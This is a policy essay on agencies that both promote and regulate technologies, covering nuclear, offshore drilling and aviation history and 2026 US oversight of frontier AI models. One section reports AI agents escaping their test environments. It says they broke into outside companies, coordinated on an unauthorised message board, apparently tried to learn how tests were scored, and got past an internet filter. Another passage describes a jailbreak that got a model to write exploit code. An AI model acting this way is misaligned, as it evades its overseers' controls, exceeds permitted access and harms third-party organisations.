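China's chatbot rules became milder once agencies responsible for economic growth joined the internet regulator in issuing them. In that case, different bodies handled promotion and regulation. Elsewhere, one body often has a *dual mandate*, meaning it must both promote and regulate a technology.

### Why promotion crowds out regulation

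Officials can show results more easily from promoting a technology than from preventing accidents, because they can count permits, investment or jobs by the end of the year but cannot count accidents that did not happen.

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model an employee who divides time between two tasks. The employer can measure the results of only one. If the employer pays for measured results, the employee neglects the other task, and a larger bonus makes the neglect worse. The employer may do better to pay a flat wage, or to give the two tasks to different people.

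Suppose a regulator has 100 staff, and its head moves 50 of them from inspecting oil rigs to approving drilling permits. Each approves four more permits a year, and each permit is worth $200,000 to the economy, so the gain is $40 million a year. With fewer inspections, the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident rises from 1% to 2%, which costs $100 million a year on average, more than the permits bring in. But a minister who stays for five years has about a 90% chance of seeing 1,000 extra permits and no accident, and will probably think the head of the agency has done well.

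Agency heads seldom earn bonuses, but ministers and legislators reward them with budgets and better jobs. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the law professor Eric Biber argues that public agencies with several goals tend to do badly on those that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. One remedy is to split the agency, though someone still has to weigh the goals against each other. Another is to have a separate agency check the work, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service does when a federal project might harm an endangered species.

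### Three American agencies

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. In 1964 and 1965, scientists revising an earlier study for the AEC estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 45,000 people. The AEC withheld the revision until 1973, when it released the papers under threat of a lawsuit. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the AEC's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as well as the agency assumed.

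In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Four years after the new regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. A presidential commission on the accident found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator, which had inherited its staff from the AEC.

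The Nuclear Regulatory Commission became much stricter after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and it authorised no new power reactor between 1978 and 2012. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand had already cut reactor orders before the accident, though critics blame the commission for the industry's decline. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as the dangers. The order restores a little of the dual mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power, which Congress ended in 1974.

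The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's royalties and regulated drilling safety. It brought in about $13 billion a year and had roughly 60 inspectors for more than 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The agency exempted BP's Macondo well from a detailed environmental study. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

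The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill concluded that the Minerals Management Service had put revenue ahead of safety. By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided the service into a revenue office, a leasing bureau and a safety bureau. The safety bureau still answered to the president, and it tightened its well control rules in 2016, loosened them in 2019 under Trump, and tightened some of them again in 2023 under Biden.

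The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote aviation from its creation in 1958. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, FAA staff had suggested that the agency consider making the airline requalify for its licence. After a cargo fire in 1988, accident investigators had asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in cargo holds like the one that burned, but the FAA had refused because of the cost.

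In October 1996, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation and made safety its highest priority. Congress did not split the agency, and the FAA still has a legal duty to encourage civil aeronautics. In 1998 the FAA required fire detectors and extinguishers in airliner cargo holds, and American airlines became extremely safe. But the FAA also let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the United States did.

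### Carrigan's objection

Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist, thinks people are too quick to blame combined mandates. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), he points out that after a disaster, people usually trace the cause to the structure of the agency involved. He compared American agencies and found that regulators with other duties performed worse on average. But his study of the Minerals Management Service did not support the usual claim that collecting revenue had corrupted its safety work. Different offices did the two jobs and had less contact than critics supposed. Presidents of both parties, Congress and many voters wanted more domestic oil, and a separate safety regulator would have faced the same demand.

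Separating promotion from regulation also has drawbacks. Officials who lease out seabed learn things about it that inspectors need to know, and separate agencies share information less easily than offices within one agency. A regulator with no duty to promote may also ignore the benefits of what it forbids, as critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did.

The later history partly supports Carrigan, since Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes both came after Congress had changed the mandates. The AEC's unpublished study is harder for him to explain. Political demand for nuclear power might have produced lenient rules under any structure, but an agency with no industry to promote would have had much less reason to withhold the study's estimate from the public. A dual mandate probably does the most harm by making an agency less willing to investigate and publish, and separating promotion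 from regulation does little to reduce pressure from above.

### The AI institutes and the European Commission

The bodies that examine frontier models in Washington, London and Brussels all belong to departments that also promote AI.

| Body | Parent | What the parent promotes | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | US Commerce Department | AI exports, data centres and American chipmakers | Tests by agreement, no power to block |
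| AI Security Institute | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | AI Growth Zones and AI in public services | Tests by agreement, no power to block |
| AI Office | European Commission | AI gigafactories and the use of AI by European companies | The Commission can demand documents, test models, impose fines and order a withdrawal |

The American AI Safety Institute is now called CAISSI and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. In March 2026, CAISSI's chief of staff listed five areas of work (NIST 2026): spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, protecting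 American AI from adversaries, and supporting its secure deployment. Only the last clearly covers whether an American model is dangerous.

In June 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But it has little money and unstable leadership. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of taking it, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in.

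CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Published evaluations are the closest thing a safety institute has to a countable result, so without them its managers have even fewer results to show alongside the growth figures of the rest of the Commerce Department. Nobody has publicly explained the decision. The reason could be a lack of staff or a worry that the reports would help attackers.

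It still publishes some work. On 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). In October the company Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with CAISSI. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This is useful, but Meta, which develops such models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025.

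Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political appointees will change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president might bring the centre prominence and money. The centre could end up with both a bigger budget and less freedom to publish.

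Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded and has kept publishing evaluations. On the day in February 2025 when the government renamed it, ministers also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute's parent department was therefore seeking Anthropic's help with public services while also testing its models. The institute cannot forbid a release, so it has never had to make a decision that would bring the two policies into conflict.

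The European Commission has the strongest powers and, for now, the weakest conflict of interest, since few frontier developers are European. The conflict would grow if a developer trained a frontier model in a gigafactory that the EU had paid for, because the AI Office would have to judge a model whose success the rest of the Commission had been promising.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 with two purposes, to keep the United States in the lead and to protect the interests of all Americans, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel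 office, according to Hindustan Times. Vice-President Vance, Defence Secretary Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Bessent are members, and David Sacks takes part from outside the government.

Under the charter, the force must plan for threats from AI "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition", as quoted in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*. *Regulatory capture* means that regulated companies end up steering the regulator, for instance towards rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Guarding against that is sensible, but the charter has no matching warning against too little regulation. The force must, however, study whether the law should require developers to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

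Clayton goes beyond the usual argument that promoting AI brings growth. He says that coming second would increase the risks, especially from adversaries, and that being first will make the country better able to deal with them. If leading is itself a safety measure, the force's two jobs of promoting and regulating AI do not conflict. That reasoning holds for dangers from a rival's AI, but not for dangers from an unverified American model, because being first does not make a model safer.

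The members differ on how serious the danger is. Bessent called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Clayton has been firmer on accidents. He told an interviewer that the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He also said in the interview that the government should keep itself informed without holding developers back.

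The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, starting a 120-day period for its work that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cyberattacks and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of models. The force discussed no new laws or rules. It had already dealt with one incident, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during testing. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a recurrence.

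On 12 November members of Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for reporting AI incidents and how businesses such as banks and power companies could report attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December administration officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord and agreed on dates for carrying it out. The dates were 31 December for hiring outside auditors and 31 January for having minimum internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

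These meetings have produced dates and plans for reporting, but the force can only make recommendations and has no power to stop a model. Its most awkward appointment is Michael's. He is building the system developers will use to report breaches and failures to the government, and at the Pentagon he is also responsible for getting their newest models to the armed forces quickly. Developers would therefore be reporting faults to a customer who dropped Anthropic earlier in the year.

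The Justice Department has a task force that both coordinates prosecutions involving AI and advises on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

### When a sponsor can restrain better than an outsider

Defenders of these arrangements can argue that a government has little control over a technology it has no part in. A government that sponsors a technology can see the machines, employs people who understand them, and can withhold money, land or contracts. Companies also tend to be more candid with a partner than with an inspector. On this view, moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department would reduce its conflict of interest but leave it less well informed.

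The US Navy's reactors are the best example. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme from 1949 to 1982 with posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so the same office built the reactors and judged their safety. The Navy reports that none of its ships has ever had a reactor accident. Rickover stayed long enough to answer for his own decisions, and a serious accident on a submarine would probably have ended the programme.

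NASA also had access, expertise and control of the money. In January 1986, engineers at one of its contractors advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold. NASA's managers, who were under pressure to keep to a crowded launch schedule, used their advantages as sponsor to press the contractor to change its advice. NASA launched the shuttle the next morning, and seven astronauts died.

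Governments can also enforce safety rules by withholding money. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made its safety rules for genetic engineering a condition of its grants. When the physician Martin Cline tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval, the NIH took away some of his funding. Academic biologists could hardly work without NIH grants, but the rules did not bind private companies, which could work without them.

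These cases suggest that sponsorship helps a government regulate when the developer badly needs something only the sponsor can provide, and when the person who can withhold it would suffer more from an accident than from a delay. Frontier AI only partly meets the first condition. American developers could manage without the Genesis Mission's money, but they would struggle to replace electricity, federal land or an export licence. The government's access to models is weaker than it looks, because CAISI tests them under agreements that it cannot force a company to sign.

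The second condition is further from being met. Most of the officials in charge have held their posts for only months. The president has told them to keep America in the lead, and a rival overtaking it would embarrass them sooner than a flaw in an AI system, which might not show for years.

A government could keep its leverage as a sponsor but let another body decide when to use it, which is close to Biber's idea of a separate agency that checks the work. The Energy Department, for example, could write into its data-centre leases at Oak Ridge that a tenant must suspend a training run if evaluators from outside the department find a specified danger. The department could then no longer overlook the finding, and the evaluators could act on it through the lease. In the United States, both would still answer to the same president, who could order the evaluators to reconsider.

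## How the United States held back frontier models in 2026

The Super Intelligence Force has no power to stop a model, but before Trump set it up, his administration had already kept two companies' best models from the public. It used an export order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI, both within a fortnight in June 2026. Three weeks before the first of these, Trump had refused to sign a much milder measure because he feared it would make America lose its lead.

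### The review that Trump would not sign

The administration became interested in reviewing models after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April and described its skill at finding software flaws. Officials drafted an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before anyone else received them. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and several companies planned to send executives, but he cancelled hours beforehand. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that the country was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

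Politico obtained the draft and published it the next day. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The lobbying firm BGR says that some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days, and that Trump reportedly backed out after David Sacks raised concerns.

American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that accepted a 90-day review could have lost most of its lead over a competitor that declined. If every American developer had accepted, only foreign developers would have gained ground.

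Trump refused a review that would have been voluntary for developers, citing the AI race. His refusal is the year's most direct evidence for the claim that a sponsoring state will not hold back a model that puts it ahead, but he changed his mind within 12 days.

### Order 14409

On 2 June Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony. The two notable changes, according to BGR, were that the review window fell from 90 days to 30 and the commerce secretary was added to the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR who used to be Vice-President Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won little more than a delay.

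Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the voluntary 30-day review works. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the classified benchmark to decide. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners who will get the model after the review, so that organisations such as power companies can repair their systems early.

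The order sets no period between release to partners and release to the public. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if large developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the problem. It also notes that the scheme focuses on cyberattacks, whereas President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had rescinded, was also concerned with AI's values. A misaligned model with only ordinary hacking skills would therefore fall outside the review.

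### Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The next day, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that Trump's order should go further and make testing mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

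Two days after the essay, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an export control directive issued on national security grounds. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5, the most capable model on public sale, had been available for three days. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script that sent it a message every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. (Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

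The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that older and weaker models, including a competitor's, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

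Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything, since nobody knows how to make a model immune. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The suspension cost the government almost nothing directly. Anthropic lost sales. At its later rate of roughly $40 billion a year, 19 days without any sales would have cost it about $2 billion, but the true figure must be far lower because its other models stayed available and Fable 5 was brand new. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their software had to find every tool that called it, and in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned them to look for indirect connections as well. The defenders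 who had Mythos 5 also lost it, which hurt American security.

### The terms of return

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. He cited "significant progress" in the negotiations in his letter, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, after customers had been without it for 19 days.

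Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and blocks dangerous requests. By its account, the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, at the price of blocking more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also made four commitments:

- Government evaluators get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
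- Anthropic tells the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- Anthropic sets aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- Anthropic works with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

Some of this was a continuation of work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The government gained earlier access and more help from Anthropic's engineers, but no new power to stop the next model.

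Anthropic says researchers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists did not share the alarm that led to the directive. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the government turned to OpenAI. On 24 June Sam Altman told staff that officials wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first time the government had asked an American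 AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The government was again worried that a capable model could be misused.

OpenAI opened the limited preview on 26 June. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so most customers waited about two weeks. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk consultancy RANE. RANE thought the two interventions threatened to slow American innovation and hand a victory to Chinese developers.

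OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best model overnight. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the preview, argued that Order 14409 was becoming an involuntary licensing system despite its text. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully create such a system without a statute authorizing it.

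A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves releases, and said that decisions on timing rest "entirely with the companies". But CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said that the government would from then on decide which partners got early access. One of CNBC's sources expected Gold Eagle to make those decisions. The White House had opened this clearinghouse in mid-July for companies and agencies to find and fix software flaws.

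### The unpublished framework and the accord

Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. According to a consultant's blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), they finished it in early August and reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but did not publish it.

The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner listed the questions this left open, including which models it covers and whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. If not, Britain's AI Security Institute would have the most to lose. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* adds that the GPT-5.6 case left unclear when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension, and what happens when time runs out. It proposes letting developers release the model if the government has not finished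 by then.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives the example of a president who lets one political party have an advanced model before an election but not the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened. But outsiders also have no evidence of restraint, because they cannot tell whether the framework has delayed any model since August.

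The White House accord of 29 September is public but milder, and it did not stop or delay any model. Amodei, whose company Anthropic signed it, writes that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already promised, who are outside testers working inside a company with much the same access as its staff (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

### Agents that broke out, and pauses the companies chose

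Officials acted in June because of what people might do with a model, but the summer's most alarming incidents concerned what models did while their developers were testing them. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mostly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

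Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. According to CyberScoop, models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their testing environments that summer.

The government had suspended Mythos 5 over a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, exposed no special ability. When Anthropic revealed that the same model had broken into real systems, no order is known to have followed. Officials may have thought one pointless, since the tests were over and the companies were already investigating. But the break-ins were much closer than the jailbreak to what people fear when they talk about losing control of AI.

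In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, apparently by its own choice. Press Trust of India reported that this followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) described the pause as the company's own decision, taken "at a real competitive cost". Officials may have pressed for it in private, but in June OpenAI had disclosed the government's request within days, so its silence this time is some evidence that there was no request.

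Anthropic postponed *pretraining* for its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some finished models until its misuse classifiers improve, and restricted its own employees' use of another. It will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

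An outsider cannot check most of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It also found that the company had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its October filing for the share sale, and that it released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

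The table sets the year's measures side by side.

| Measure | What stopped | Stated danger | Who bore the cost | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump shelves the review order, 21 May | The review itself, not a model | Losing the lead over China | Nobody directly | 12 days | Trump signed a version with a shorter review |
| Order 14409, 2 June | Release to partners, if the developer agrees | Cyberattacks | Developers that take part | Up to 30 days a model | Still in force |
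| Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Foreigners' access by order, everyone's in practice | A jailbreak of the cyber safeguards | Anthropic, its customers and partners | 19 days for Fable 5, 14 for Mythos 5's first American partners | A new classifier and four commitments |
| Request on GPT-5.6, 24 June | General release | Cyberattacks | OpenAI and customers outside the preview | About two weeks from the preview | The administration's approval |
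| Unpublished framework, August | Unknown | Cyberattacks | Unknown | No end date | Still in force |
| White House accord, 29 September | Nothing | None tied to a particular model | Signatories, which pay for audits | No end date | Still in force |
| OpenAI's own pause, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents getting past their controls | OpenAI | Until OpenAI trusts its new safeguards | OpenAI's own judgment |
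| Anthropic's own delay, November | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment work falling behind | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Anthropic's own judgment |

The government never stopped anyone from training a model; only developers halted training. The two stops the government did impose each lasted less than three weeks, and both were responses to a danger that a company's filters could plausibly reduce.

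### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for on 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Amodei published an essay proposing principles for a law that would apply only to frontier developers. The Spanish-language site Diario TI summarises five of them in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and report serious incidents.
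2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency extends the period, before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, except for safety work.
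5. An agency such as CAISSI sets capability thresholds, and no developer may train or deploy a model beyond them until its safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei still thinks a general halt to AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first. His fifth principle would let the government stop a training run, which it did not try to do in 2026. The initial wait under his fourth principle would be mandatory and could last as long as the voluntary 90-day review that Trump refused in May. The Business Times reported that Amodei also backed tighter controls on chip exports to China. A slower American industry would lose less of its lead if Chinese developers could not buy the chips they need to catch up.

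Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. They proposed raising these limits as safety methods improve. They would measure progress mainly by *perplexity*, which tracks how well a model predicts the next word. Past the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what its models do. OpenAI said it made such decisions without knowing whether other developers held themselves to similar standards.

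Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that OpenAI's essay relies on standards that developers share and gives governments no specific role. The essay also doesn't explain who would check compliance. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

Both companies are therefore asking for restraints on their competitors as well as themselves. Such restraints would suit a company that is already slowing down, and a rule that only large developers can afford to follow would protect them from newcomers. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly addresses that worry. The requests also bear on the claim at issue, because a government has less to fear from its national champions if it slows AI development at their urging.

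### Why the government acted against Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order ruling out licences, his administration issued a directive that led to Fable 5, the best American model, being taken off the market in under five hours. The directive barred only foreigners, and Anthropic complied by shutting off access for everyone, so the suspension is weaker evidence than it may seem that a government promoting AI will halt its leading model. But Anthropic announced the shutdown the same evening, so officials knew Americans had lost access too, and they left the order in place for two weeks before making any exception.

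Officials probably feared that hostile hackers would use the jailbreak, and used export law because it was quick. The order's wording suggests that they instead wanted to deny the technology to foreigners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order in those terms, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. But once Anthropic had added a classifier, the government let it sell Fable 5 worldwide again, which it would have had no reason to do if it mainly wanted to keep the model American.

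Others suspect that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. A grudge may explain why the order came without warning or discussion, but not why the government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later, although it was on good terms with OpenAI. The Pentagon had been trying since February to drive Anthropic out of its supply chain, and the Center for American Progress cites "bad blood" as a reason not to trust the administration's motives. The evidence for the danger was thin, the letter gave no reasons, and Anthropic received an order where OpenAI received a request. But a request was enough for OpenAI because it had not yet launched its model, and the information came from Amazon, which was working with Anthropic on cyber defence. The think tank also concedes that another administration might have done much the same to Anthropic.

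Inexperience may explain some of the interventions that look malicious. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called them an overreaction to predictable problems. He said the administration that intervened had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed, which left an "almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS quotes him. An office with too few specialists could easily mistake an ordinary jailbreak for an emergency or miss a real one.

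On balance, the case shows that this administration will interrupt sales of a leading American model, despite some harm to American industry, when it fears that outsiders will misuse it. It is weaker evidence of what the administration would do if a suspension threatened the country's lead in the AI race, because this one reduced that lead only slightly. Anthropic could keep training its next model throughout, and Amodei puts American developers at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In mid-July, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race". If Kimi K3 had come out a month earlier, officials would have had to decide whether to keep Fable 5 switched off while a Chinese model of similar ability was on sale.

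## Technologies that sponsoring states gave up

In June 2026 American officials never had to decide whether to keep their best model switched off while a rival sold one of similar ability. Congress faced a similar choice in March 1971, and it stopped funding an American supersonic airliner that was years behind Europe's. Other governments have also abandoned technologies after years of work and heavy spending, and the records show what changed their minds.

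### The American supersonic airliner

President Kennedy announced the supersonic transport (SST) programme in June 1963, largely because Britain and France had agreed the previous November to build Concorde. Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency, warned Kennedy that a successful Concorde would eliminate more than 50,000 American jobs and that a president might one day have to fly in a foreign aircraft. Horwitch (1982) recounts in *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* that Pan American Airlines added to the pressure by ordering six Concordes the day before the announcement. The government was to pay 75% of the development cost, and advisers soon recommended raising its share to 90%.

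Most senior American officials did not take Concorde very seriously. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, chaired a committee that oversaw the American programme from 1964, and he predicted that the American plane would be "far more successful commercially". The director of the CIA advised treating British and French forecasts with great scepticism. In January 1966 Stephen Enke, an economist working for McNamara, went to Paris and London to explore whether both sides might slow down in proportion. The attempt dismayed the FAA, which wanted the plane soon. Somebody leaked the talks to the British press, and the two programmes carried on separately.

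Foreign competition still protected the SST for years. When critics attacked its cost or noise, supporters could point to Concorde, and Horwitch thinks the programme might otherwise have collapsed long before 1971. By 1966 the government had put about $400 million into it, according to American Heritage magazine.

The opposition that ended the programme came from outside the government. Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* traces its first phase to one man, Bo Lundberg. People objected most to the sonic boom, the shock wave that reaches the ground along a supersonic aircraft's path, and later to possible damage to the ozone layer. *Advice and Dissent* records that Senator Barry Goldwater accused scientists who opposed the plane of "scare techniques" like those that some of them had used against the hydrogen bomb. President Nixon decided in September 1969 to continue, and Concorde flew faster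 than sound for the first time the next month. But in March 1971 both houses of Congress voted against further funding, the Senate by 51 to 46. Horwitch's full history of the dispute, *Clipped Wings* (1982), attributes the defeat to a grass-roots movement.

The United States could bear losing the race to build a supersonic airliner. American companies dominated the market for ordinary jets, and Boeing's 747 had entered service in January 1970. In 1973 the United States also banned civil supersonic flights over its land, which shrank Concorde's market. A government whose country has many rich customers can deny a rival much of the profit from a commercial product, but it cannot reduce the value of a rival's weapon this way.

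### Why Britain and France finished Concorde

In 1962 Britain and France expected Concorde to cost between £150 million and £170 million. By mid-1968 they had committed more than $2 billion in subsidies, loans and loan guarantees. Only their state airlines flew it regularly, and they had 14 aircraft between them.

The French government wanted Concorde for prestige. In October 1966 the CIA reported that President de Gaulle saw it as a way to demonstrate the technical competence of a major power. The British had doubts almost from the start. The Labour government elected in 1964 reviewed the project and wanted to leave, but the treaty with France had no exit clause and ministers feared that France would sue. Enke reported that the British also thought they had to take part in Concorde to avoid a French veto on their entry to the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union. De Gaulle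 vetoed their application in 1967 anyway.

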